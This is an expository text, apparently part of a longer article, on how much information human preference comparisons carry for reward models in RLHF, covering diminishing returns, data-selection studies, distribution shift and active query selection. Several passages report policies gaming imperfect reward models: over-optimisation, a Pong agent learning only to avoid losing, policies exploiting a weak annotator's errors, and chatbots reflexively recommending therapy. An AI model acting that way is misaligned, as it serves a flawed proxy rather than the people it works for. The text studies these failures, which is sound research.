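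The range therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as for random questions. Choosing questions well still reduces how many the robot needs. The gap between 2 and 8 metres per second is 30 times as wide as the gap between 4.9 and 5.1, and when the robot's uncertainty is small, the wider comparison carries about 900 times as much information. But the speeds have to stay between 0 and 10, so once the robot uses the widest gap available, it can't gain any more information by widening the gap.

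The same reasoning applies to reward functions with many weights. The Fisher information of a comparison has an upper limit, because p(1 − p) is at most ¼ and the difference between the outputs' features is bounded. A learner that chooses its comparisons can bring each one closer to that limit, which improves the constant, but the total information from n comparisons still grows at most in proportion to n.

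A better constant can still save many comparisons. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a learner that must predict the preferred output in every pair from a finite pool. It succeeds once its uncertainty about each reward difference is smaller than the difference itself. Since uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n after n comparisons, halving the reward difference of the hardest pair roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Their method concentrates on pairs whose winner is still in doubt and ignores pairs with an obvious winner, even if the exact reward difference is very uncertain. They prove that the number of comparisons it needs is close to the theoretical minimum, up to a constant that depends on how large the reward differences can be.

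Learning can be fast even when answers are noisy. If a person is right 90% of the time however close the choice, and the robot always splits its current probabilities in half, every answer carries 0.531 bits, including the hundredth. For a method of this type, a guarantee in Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* puts the expected excess error below 0.0005 after 100 questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information per answer declines because the noise grows as the choice gets closer. With such noise, Castro and Nowak write, labels near the boundary between two answers are "almost devoid of information".

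### If the learner does not know the curve

The claim that active choice improves only the constant depends on the learner knowing that preferences follow a logistic curve. Castro and Nowak analyse learners that know only roughly how the probability of an answer behaves near the boundary, where it crosses 50%. In the case they consider most likely in practice, the probability crosses 50% in a roughly straight line.

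With one feature, active choice then improves the rate at which excess error falls, from n^(−2/3) for the best random method to 1/n for the best active method. To cut the excess error to a tenth, the active learner needs ten times as many answers and the random learner about 32 times as many.

The two results differ because a learner that knows the curve can use answers far from the boundary. From a comparison that people decide 90 to 10, it can work out where the odds would be even. A learner that doesn't know the curve has to collect answers close to the boundary, and random questions are seldom that close.

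Hanneke and Yang (2015) show in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that, under a standard model of noise near a boundary, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than random learning for a broad range of classifiers, when both methods are judged by their worst case. But in Castro and Nowak's analysis, this advantage nearly disappears when there are many features and the boundary is irregular. With ten features and the least smooth boundary they allow, the error falls as n^(−0.18) for active learning and n^(−0.17) for random learning.

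A neural reward model lies between these cases. It assumes the logistic curve, but it has to learn which features of an output matter, so neither rate applies to it directly.

### Information and prediction loss

For randomly drawn comparisons, the information in the next answer also has a simple relation to prediction loss. Take an ideal Bayesian learner, one that starts with correct probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them exactly. Its expected loss on a new comparison is its average surprise at the answer, which is H(answer) given the data so far. A perfect reward model would still incur the average of H(answer | r), because human noise remains. This is the noise floor. Subtracting one from the other gives

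expected loss − noise floor = information in the next comparison

The right side is the two-term formula for information gain, so the equality is exact. Xu and Raginsky prove the equality for any source that fits their assumptions. In the plate example, the noise floor is 0.469 bits. The robot's expected loss is 1 bit before the first answer and 0.680 bits before the second, so it exceeds the noise floor by 0.531 and 0.211 bits, which are the same as the information gains.

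For a reward function with ten weights, the d/(2n) law gives a learning curve that flattens quickly. If the noise floor is 0.500 nats, the expected loss is about 0.550 after 100 comparisons and 0.505 after 1,000. The area between the curve and the floor equals the total information the comparisons have supplied.

The gap also limits how often the learner can predict wrongly. Xu and Raginsky show that an ideal learner's error rate exceeds a perfect reward model's by at most the square root of half the information, measured in nats. In the same example, the limit is 16 percentage points after 100 comparisons and 5 points after 1,000.

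The equality makes it possible to estimate the information in human comparisons from the learning curves of real reward models. However, imperfect training adds to these models' loss, so their expected distance from the noise floor is an upper limit on the information an ideal learner would gain. The noise floor is also usually unknown. If a reward model's loss levels off at 0.55, the floor may be 0.54, in which case further random comparisons carry almost no information, or it may be 0.40, in which case the model is failing to learn information that the answers still carry.

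## Do language reward models learn most from their first comparisons?

Published learning curves mostly fit the theory that each new comparison improves a reward model less than earlier ones did. The main exception is at the start, where some models learn almost nothing until they have about 2,000 comparisons. Accuracy can also level off while people's answers still carry information, so a flat accuracy curve does not prove that a model has learned what people want.

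The experiments here all use fixed collections of outputs, so they leave out the new kinds of output a policy produces as it trains.

### What each doubling of the data adds

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%.

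Because each doubling of the data brings the same gain, each new comparison adds less as the dataset grows. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons takes 8,000 new ones and brings a gain of 1.1%, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 takes 32,000 new ones for the same gain. A comparison in the later batch therefore added about a quarter as much as one in the earlier batch.

Even so, this curve flattens more slowly than it should under the d/(2n) law, where each doubling helps less than the one before. But the law may not hold for language models, and three doublings are too few to tell a constant gain from a slowly shrinking one.

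A neural network may learn little from its first comparisons, even though an ideal learner would gain most from them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a large reward model as a simulated annotator, reports that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, all of them improved with more data. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the final policy, but using four times as many comparisons once each helped substantially, so the models were limited by the number of comparisons rather than by training steps.

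Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) cover a much wider range in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their simulated annotator was a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them up, and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they took the response that the small model scored highest among up to 8,192, and measured how far the annotator's score for it exceeded the average.

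This improvement grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The formula implies the following progress between the smallest and largest datasets.

| Comparisons | Share of the total improvement from 600 to 300,000 |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 41% |
| 60,000 | 77% |
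| 300,000 | 100% |

The first 2% of the data thus accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement. The exact formula is less certain than the general shape, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest model almost as well, at 99.0%. The comparisons came in blocks of 300 per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and some of the later improvement may come from more prompts rather than more answers.

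The curve would flatten even with perfect information about the reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and even with the exact reward of each, a policy could do no better than choose the best one. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of N responses is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is 3.7 for 1,000 responses and 5.3 for a million. A policy's reward can therefore flatten because excellent responses are rare, so the flattening doesn't measure how much information the comparisons carry.

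*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) looked at the whole training process and concluded that gains from additional data "quickly become limited". Yet improvement can continue slowly for a long time. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) report in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that the developers of Llama 2 found reward model accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million comparisons.

There is little evidence from current human data. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no developer had released an open model with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also describes why early comparisons can be the worst. In a typical six-week contract with a data supplier, the first weeks are spent on calibration, and developers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. They hope to see the data improve their model by the fourth or fifth week.

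### Four datasets compared

How quickly extra comparisons become less useful depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public sets of comparisons, and examined each set's effective sample size, its tolerance of wrong labels and the information content of its pairs. HH-RLHF covers the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies, UltraFeedback covers general instructions, LMSYS comes from the Chatbot Arena website, and SafeRLHF focuses on safety.

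To study effective sample size, they measured the gain in accuracy per doubling of the data and the share of each dataset that a model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. Models needed only 10–25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, but at least half of SafeRLHF. SafeRLHF also had the largest average gain per doubling, at 2.4–4.7%. Dataset size does not explain this, since LMSYS is about as large. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller models.

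The 95% threshold makes learning look faster than it is, because random guessing already gets half the comparisons right. Suppose a model trained on the full dataset reaches 70% accuracy. A model then meets the threshold at 66.5%, while guessing alone reaches 71% of the full-data accuracy. The model at 66.5% has made 16.5 of the 20 points of improvement over guessing, or about 83%, and the rest of the data adds the other 3.5 points.

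Accuracy on a dataset's own held-out pairs is also a narrow test, so Shen and colleagues used RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning. On this benchmark, the subject of the training comparisons mattered more than their number. More data often failed to improve scores and sometimes lowered them. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety, and 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

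The researchers tested tolerance of wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. With 30% of the labels swapped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their peak accuracy. The lowest figure was 78.9%, for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF.

Measured in information, the damage was much greater. An otherwise certain answer carries at most 1 bit, but a 30% chance of being swapped reduces that to 0.12 bits. Most of this loss doesn't show up in accuracy, because accuracy counts only which response has the higher score. Swapping 30% of labels turns a 90% preference into a 66% preference, but most labels still favor the same response. Shen and colleagues saw predictions move towards 50% as they added noise.

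The result suggests that these datasets contain many more answers than a model needs to rank the easier pairs, but it does not show that label noise is harmless. Here too, percentages of peak accuracy can mislead. If the model that kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy had peaked at 65%, it would have ended at 51%, barely better than guessing.

Shen and colleagues' measure of information is cruder than the one in earlier sections. They used a small language model to turn each response in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then computed how similar the two lists were. They classed pairs with a similarity below 0.8 as "high information". Compared with training on random samples of the same size, training on these pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

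Such a rule can remove near-duplicates, but it doesn't account for what the reward model has already learned. Two very different replies, one helpful and one gibberish, pass the test even if every model can rank them correctly. The researchers suggest that how useful a pair is may depend on the model being trained.

### Training on a tenth of the data

If most comparisons are redundant, a small part of a dataset should work nearly as well as all of it. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) trained a reward model with about two billion parameters on four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 comparisons. The table gives its total score on RewardBench.

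| Dataset | Random tenth | Selected tenth | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.8% | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 71.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 73.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

A random tenth of the data came within 1.3 to 6.2 points of the full dataset. The selected tenth did better than the random one, but the full dataset had a higher total than the selected tenth in three of four cases.

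Qi and colleagues selected pairs using a language model already trained with DPO. They computed how much more that training had raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, and kept the pairs with the smallest differences, including negative ones, where training had favored the rejected response. They argue that small differences produce strong training signals and that the outcome of a comparison is most uncertain when the difference is zero, although that uncertainty may come from noise in the human judgments.

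The method cannot reduce annotation, because computing the lead requires knowing which response won. It also needs a model already trained on many other comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that existing datasets contain redundant pairs, but not that anyone could have identified them before paying for the comparisons.

Qi and colleagues also trained policies on the same subsets with DPO and had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers with a baseline's. On three of the four datasets, policies trained on a random tenth of the data had a higher win rate than those trained on all of it. So if a selected subset beats the full dataset, that is weak evidence for the selection rule unless the subset also beats a random one of the same size.

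The best-known result in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) lacks that control. Their method ranks prompts instead of pairs. A language model writes five responses to a prompt, a reward model predicts the preference in each pair, and the variance of these predictions is the prompt's score. DPO reached a win rate of 37.0% when trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts, and 36.4% when trained on all of them.

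Their experiments on halves of a dataset did include random selection, and the top half beat a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on a length-adjusted win rate. Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, but Qi and colleagues list them as synthetic and explain that an automated system scored the responses. The 10% result is therefore little evidence of how well the method handles noise in human labels.

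Prompt variance is highest when the reward model's predictions are close to 0% or 100%, so this method favours pairs with an obvious winner. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also favour such pairs, but select them individually. They trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, then trained a new one on the pairs to which the first gave the largest reward differences. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to the dataset's chosen responses.

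| Language model | Full dataset | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best filtered subsets held 40–60% of the data. Each subset figure is the best result from several sizes, which favours the subsets over the full dataset. Still, the filtered subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 9 points.

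When Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the smallest reward differences, accuracy fell below 50%. Qi and colleagues, however, got their best results from pairs with small leads. Noise in the human labels may explain part of this conflict. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each, and its verdicts were less consistent when the reward difference was small. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, its verdicts matched the original labels 83% of the time.

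The studies agree that a model can often do without much of its data, but they disagree about which comparisons it can do without. Label quality may explain the disagreement, since close comparisons may be mostly noise in a dataset with many unreliable labels, but pairs the model has yet to learn in a dataset with consistent ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the small-lead rule also beat random selection on SHP, whose labels are human, and because pure noise would lower accuracy to 50% but no further.

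### Four reasons for a flat curve

An accuracy curve may flatten because the model has learned the reward function, because human noise limits how well anyone can predict the answers, because the model is too small, or because the test cannot measure further improvement. The model has little left to learn about the reward only in the first case.

Researchers often estimate how much human noise limits a reward model's measured accuracy by checking how often two annotators agree. For summaries of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues report an agreement rate of 66.9%. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on Reddit summaries, matched the annotators' choices 66.5% of the time. The model may still have had room to improve, because a perfect reward model can score higher than the agreement rate.

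The same rate of agreement between annotators can imply different ceilings on a reward model's accuracy, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose that on every pair a share q of annotators prefers the more popular output. Two independent annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a model that always picks the more popular output is right with probability q. An agreement rate of 66.9% therefore implies a ceiling of 79.1%. Now suppose annotators are unanimous on about a third of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. They still agree 66.9% of the time, but a perfect model also scores only 66.9%.

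Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between these two figures, so the agreement rate is the lowest possible ceiling. The summary model could have been as much as 12.6 points below its actual ceiling. When the researchers compared Reddit summaries themselves, they agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the ceiling for similar judges is between 73% and 84%.

The same two cases also put limits on the noise floor, which is the loss a perfect reward model would have. At 66.9% agreement, the floor would be 0.51 nats if all pairs were equally noisy, and 0.46 nats if annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others. If the floor is 0.50 nats, for example, a reward model with a loss of 0.55 is 0.05 nats above it, so the next random comparison carries at most about 0.07 bits for an ideal learner. Before any training, with a loss of 0.69, the gap would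 have been 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. The information per answer would have fallen by about three-quarters, but 1,000 further answers could still supply up to 72 bits.

Researchers can test whether a model is too small by training a larger one on the same comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8%, more than the 1.1% from doubling the data. The smaller models had evidently not used all the information in the answers. Size can also help because larger models learn more in pretraining, before they are trained on any comparisons. That would fit Shen and colleagues' finding that larger models gain less from extra data.

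Tests can miss improvement in several ways. In one test in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the 6.7-billion-parameter model chose between a correct summary and a version with the people's roles swapped. It preferred the correct version 97.2% of the time, which leaves almost no room to improve. In another test, annotators made small edits to improve summaries. The same model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edit also made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, which shows a bias towards long summaries that was not visible in the average.

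Accuracy can also miss changes that matter to the policy. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, filtering the data raised the Llama-2 policy's win rate by almost 10 points, while the accuracy of the Llama-2 reward models stayed about the same. Before concluding that a model has learned the reward function, one would want to see that a larger model does no better, harder tests show no gap, and the loss is close to the noise floor.

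### Which preferences take more data?

The category scores in Qi and colleagues show how much the answer can vary within one dataset. The table compares a random tenth of Skywork, about 7,700 comparisons, with all 77,000.

| RewardBench category | Random tenth of Skywork | All of Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Harder chat comparisons | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 77.8% | 80.1% |
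| Reasoning | 63.4% | 83.5% |

The other 69,000 comparisons did not improve accuracy on ordinary chat but raised it by 20 points on reasoning, so someone who looked only at chat would have stopped collecting data far too early. The selected tenth scored 61.4% on reasoning, no better than the random tenth.

On the other three datasets, the full data raised the reasoning score by less than 2 points over a random tenth. Extra comparisons presumably help only if they contain relevant examples. With SHP, the largest gain was on the harder chat comparisons, where the score rose from 51.6% to 60.4%.

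Reward models thus learn broad preferences between ordinary chatbot replies quickly, at least when they start from a capable language model. Safety preferences take longer, since training on SafeRLHF took at least half the data to reach 95% of final accuracy, and reasoning preferences in Skywork were not learned quickly. A likely reason is that pretraining already teaches a model much of what makes a reply fluent and relevant, so a few thousand comparisons are enough to teach it that people want those qualities. Judging whether an argument is correct is a separate skill, which the model may have to learn from the comparisons themselves.

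## Does a changing policy make comparisons informative again?

A changing policy often makes comparisons informative again, because training changes the outputs that people compare. Researchers call this change distribution shift. The policy moves towards outputs the reward model scores highly, and soon produces replies or movements unlike those in earlier comparisons. The reward model has little data on these new outputs, so model uncertainty rises again and the next comparison can carry more information than the last.

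The earlier proof of diminishing returns still holds, but it assumes that all the pairs come from one source. Some of the learner's uncertainty about the reward function is about features that the early outputs lacked, so no early comparison could have reduced it.

A changing policy can also make comparisons less informative. As the policy improves, its outputs tend to become more alike, so people find it harder to say which is better and their answers become noisier.

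### When does the new information outweigh the noise?

The earlier approximation, ½ p(1 − p) β² V nats, covers both effects, since β falls when people judge less reliably and V rises with the learner's uncertainty about the reward difference. If the reward of each output has a standard deviation of s, and the two rewards have a correlation of ρ, then

V = 2s²(1 − ρ)

Unfamiliar outputs raise s, and similar outputs raise ρ. Because s is squared, tripling it offsets a ninefold fall in 1 − ρ. The table shows examples for a pair where the reward model gives each output a 50% chance of being preferred.

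| Outputs | s | ρ | β | Approximate information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.007 bits |
| Unfamiliar, as varied as before | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.065 bits |
| Unfamiliar, with differences that people judge less reliably | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.016 bits |
| Unfamiliar, but nearly alike | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.006 bits |

A pair of outputs can be informative even when they are close in quality. If a better policy moves the learner's predictions from 95% to 50% while V and β stay the same, each answer carries about five times as much information. The human's answers become noisier, but the learner's uncertainty about them grows by more.

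The information per comparison can rise and then fall as a policy develops a new behavior. Suppose a chatbot starts to cite sources, which no earlier reply did, and the reward model assigns equal probability to people valuing this at +1 and at −1. A comparison between a reply with sources and an otherwise equal one without them carries 0.16 bits. When 1% of replies cite sources, only 2% of random pairs contain one reply with sources and one without, so the average is 0.003 bits per comparison. The average peaks at 0.08 bits when half the replies cite sources, and falls to zero when all of them do. Comparing two current replies can then no longer show whether people like citations, although comparing a current reply with an older one still can.

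### What happens without new comparisons?

If a policy keeps training and nobody judges its new outputs, its predicted reward can keep rising while people would like the outputs less and less. This is called reward over-optimisation, and it happens because every reward model makes errors on unfamiliar outputs and training favours the outputs whose scores are too high.

Christiano and colleagues saw this in 2017 when they gathered all their queries at the beginning of training instead of throughout. They used simulated answers, 700 on each robotics task and 5,500 on each Atari game. The resulting reward models captured only part of the true reward, and the policies performed poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. This was probably because an untrained player loses many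 points and wins few, so the early clips contained little evidence about winning.

Their usual method spread the comparisons over the whole of training, at a rate that fell in inverse proportion to the time already spent training. Each doubling of the agent's experience therefore received about the same number of comparisons. This schedule gave them a good reward model early and saved some comparisons for the new situations the agent would reach later.

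*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's outputs may leave the reward model wrong about outputs the policy produces later. This happens when the reward model cannot represent the true reward function exactly, because training then fits it best to the outputs in its training data.

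Suppose people prefer longer replies up to 300 words and shorter ones after that, but the reward model can only represent a straight-line relationship between length and reward. If every reply in its data is under 300 words, it will learn that longer is better, however many comparisons it gets. The policy will then write far too much. An ensemble of such models would agree on the mistake, so looking for disagreement between them would not show that comparisons between long replies are worth collecting.

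Too little data can also cause over-optimisation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They trained policies against one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the model used for checking giving lower scores. Since both halves came from the same source, this gap reflects errors peculiar to one half of the data, not errors that both models share.

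Over-optimisation led some of the team's earlier chatbots to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers believe they had trained these policies too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. For the harmlessness data, they had asked people to pick the more harmful of two replies, so the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a sensitive question looks like.

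### How much do new rounds of comparisons help?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured over-optimisation over four rounds of collecting comparisons. In each round, a model with seven billion parameters simulated a human annotator and compared pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a small reward model on these comparisons, trained a policy of 410 million parameters against it, and used that policy to write the replies for the next round.

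KL divergence measures how far each policy moved from its starting point by comparing the two policies' output probabilities. Beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, the policy from the first round collapsed, and its average score from the simulated annotator became negative. Policies trained in the fourth round kept positive scores at similar divergences.

The best fourth-round results came from combining the comparisons from all four rounds, but that also meant four times as much data. The version that discarded the older comparisons each round is a better test of the value of new outputs. Its last reward model learned from only 1,000 comparisons, as the first one did, yet its policy did not collapse, so the difference must come largely from which outputs the annotator compared. This version had only four runs, while most of the others had eight.

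For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. In this version of the experiment, each round restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model, so later policies may have again produced outputs that earlier comparisons covered. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round. The simulated annotator may also have been better than a person at telling similar outputs apart, in which case the experiment understates the effect of human noise.

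Other recent work also supports collecting comparisons during training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 comparisons, collected as the policy changed, to match a method that used 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, though they also actively selected which comparisons to collect.

Evidence from human annotators is older. In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared two ways of spending about 44,000 comparisons on the helpfulness of a chatbot. One dataset contained only replies from their initial model. The other had equal parts from three sources:

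- the initial model
- a system that wrote several replies, most often 16, and kept the one with the highest predicted reward
- policies trained with RLHF, which the team updated roughly every week for five weeks

They trained one policy on each dataset with the same settings, and people clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture. The average comparison in the mixture was therefore more useful for training. But the mixture was also more varied, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of newer outputs from that of variety. It also relied on a single pair of training runs, and the researchers thought annotator quality had probably improved during the project.

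### Do better policies make the choice harder?

Bai and colleagues also tested their final reward model on comparisons from each source. It predicted people's choices 74% of the time for the initial model's replies, 70% for the highest-scoring replies and 67% for replies from the RLHF policies. Accuracy was also lower on pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and it fell further as the threshold rose.

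They give three explanations for this decline. Sophisticated replies may take more skill to judge, the training data contain few excellent replies, and two excellent replies usually have similar scores. New comparisons can directly fix only the shortage of excellent replies. Judging sophisticated replies may require a more capable reward model, and when scores are similar, even a perfect reward model would find it hard to predict which reply a person will prefer.

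Lower accuracy therefore does not imply less information. If a calibrated reward model gives every pair the same odds, p(1 − p) is 0.19 at 74% accuracy and 0.22 at 67%. With the same V and β, the comparisons at 67% would carry about 15% more information. Whether they do depends on how much the replies still differ and how reliably people can judge them.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF tends to make a policy's outputs less diverse. They partly countered this by collecting comparisons of outputs from several versions of the policy at once. In the example of the chatbot that cites sources, mixing versions would keep some replies without sources among those compared.

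*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot, provides a larger record of collection rounds. Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Before each new round of tuning, the team gathered comparisons of replies from the chatbot's latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs unlike its training data.

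Annotators also rated how much better their chosen reply was. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs they rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this change to better chatbots, whose replies were more often equally good. The cause is less certain because the prompts and reply lengths also changed. The team asked annotators to write simple prompts at first and harder ones later, and the average reply grew from 159 to 259 tokens (word fragments).

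The final reward models did much worse on close pairs. The table gives their accuracy on helpfulness and safety comparisons held out of training.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen reply | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

At least some of this pattern comes from human noise, since Meta found that annotators also agreed with one another less often when the replies were similar. Suppose the helpfulness reward model ranked every pair correctly, so that all its measured errors came from noise in the human labels, and that pairs with the same rating were equally noisy. A comparison would then carry at most 0.29 bits when one reply was rated "significantly better" and at most 0.006 bits, about a fiftieth as much, when the two were nearly tied.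 The true gap is probably smaller, since the reward model surely made some of the errors itself.

So the later batches probably contained more comparisons that added very little information. But the batches were useful overall, because the reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended. Meta's figures do not show how much of that improvement came from new kinds of reply and how much from larger batches.

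### Can new comparisons rescue a policy?

A policy that has already over-optimised may not recover when people start judging its outputs. In one version of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, each round continued training the previous policy instead of restarting from the fine-tuned model. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this to its outputs becoming less varied after so much training. A policy with little variety rarely produces better outputs, and its outputs are too alike for comparisons between them to carry much information.

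New comparisons also help only if the answers reflect what people want. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train small language models on comparisons of their current replies. Simulated annotators of differing quality judged the comparisons. When a weak annotator judged harmlessness, the policies often reached win rates above 90% according to that annotator, but some lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The comparisons always used the current policy's replies, but the policy had learned to exploit the annotator's mistakes.

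## How do active methods find comparisons that still carry information?

An active method estimates how much of the reward model's uncertainty more data could reduce, and uses that estimate to predict how informative each candidate comparison would be. The quality of the estimate matters most late in training, when people's answers to most candidates are either predictable or close to random. Several well-known selection rules don't distinguish comparisons with near-random answers from those where the model is uncertain because it has too little data.

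### The procedure

Nearly all the methods repeat the same steps:

1. Hold several reward functions that all fit the answers so far. Their differences represent the model uncertainty.
2. Collect a pool of candidate pairs.
3. Score each pair with the selection rule.
4. Send the highest-scoring pair, or a batch of pairs, to the annotator.
5. Update the reward functions with the new answers and return to step 2.

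In robotics, the reward is often a weighted sum of a few features, so the learner can sample sets of weights. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) draws 1,000 sets each round with the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits likely weights more often than unlikely ones.

*Reviving The Classics* uses the same loop for language models. Each round starts with 500 prompts and ten responses to each, which makes 22,500 possible pairs. The program scores a random 20,000 of them, has a simulated annotator judge 125 to 1,000 of those, and retrains a small reward network.

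### One choice, worked by hand

Suppose a learner considers four reward functions equally likely and can ask a human to compare one of three pairs of outputs. The table gives the chance that the human prefers output A under each reward function.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | 51% | 70% | 95% |
| Reward function 2 | 51% | 70% | 95% |
| Reward function 3 | 51% | 40% | 95% |
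| Reward function 4 | 51% | 40% | 5% |
| Average prediction | 51% | 55% | 72.5% |

Three common rules each choose a different pair.

| Rule | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 1.000 bits | 0.993 bits | 0.849 bits | Pair 1 |
| Vote disagreement | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Pair 2 |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.067 bits | 0.562 bits | Pair 3 |

Answer entropy uses only the average prediction. Vote disagreement is the share of reward functions that favour A times the share that favour B, which gives ½ × ½ for Pair 2 and ¾ × ¼ for Pair 3. Information gain is answer entropy minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For Pair 3, that average is 0.286 bits, which leaves an information gain of 0.562 bits.

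The rule that selected Pair 3 chose best, because the answer to that pair changes the probabilities most. If the person picks B, the probability of reward function 4 rises from 25% to 86%, and if they pick A, it falls to 2%. An answer to Pair 2 changes each reward function's probability only a little. An answer to Pair 1 changes nothing, because all four reward functions predicted it equally well.

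Bıyık and colleagues give a formula in *Asking Easy Questions* that computes information gain directly from M sampled reward functions:

information gain ≈ (1/M) × sum over answers y and samples r of P(y | r) log2 [P(y | r) / P(y)]

Here P(y) is the average of P(y | r) over the samples. The formula gives the same 0.562 bits for Pair 3.

### Entropy and volume removal

Answer entropy takes little compute because it needs only one reward model, but it doesn't fall to zero as the model learns. Once the model has learned how people choose, the remaining entropy comes from noise in their answers, so a learner that keeps selecting high-entropy comparisons will eventually drift towards those where people are about equally likely to choose either option.

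Volume removal is an older rule from robotics with the same weakness. In their paper on *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) trace the rule to work by Sadigh and colleagues in 2017. It treats the learner's probabilities as a volume spread over all possible reward functions. An answer shrinks the volume at each reward function in proportion to how unlikely that function made the answer. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes a cautious version, which considers how much volume each of the two possible answers would remove and chooses the comparison for which the smaller amount is largest.

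If the average prediction for A is p, the answer A removes a share 1 − p of the volume and the answer B removes a share p. The two versions of the rule are therefore

cautious score = the smaller of p and 1 − p

expected score = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Both depend only on the average prediction and peak at 50%, so for two-way comparisons they rank pairs exactly as entropy does.

If the robot shows the same clip twice, every reward function predicts 50%, so the average is 50% and the expected score is ½, the highest possible. Bıyık and colleagues prove more generally that K identical options reach the maximum score of 1 − 1/K. In the worked example, two identical clips would score 0.50, compared with 0.40 for Pair 3.

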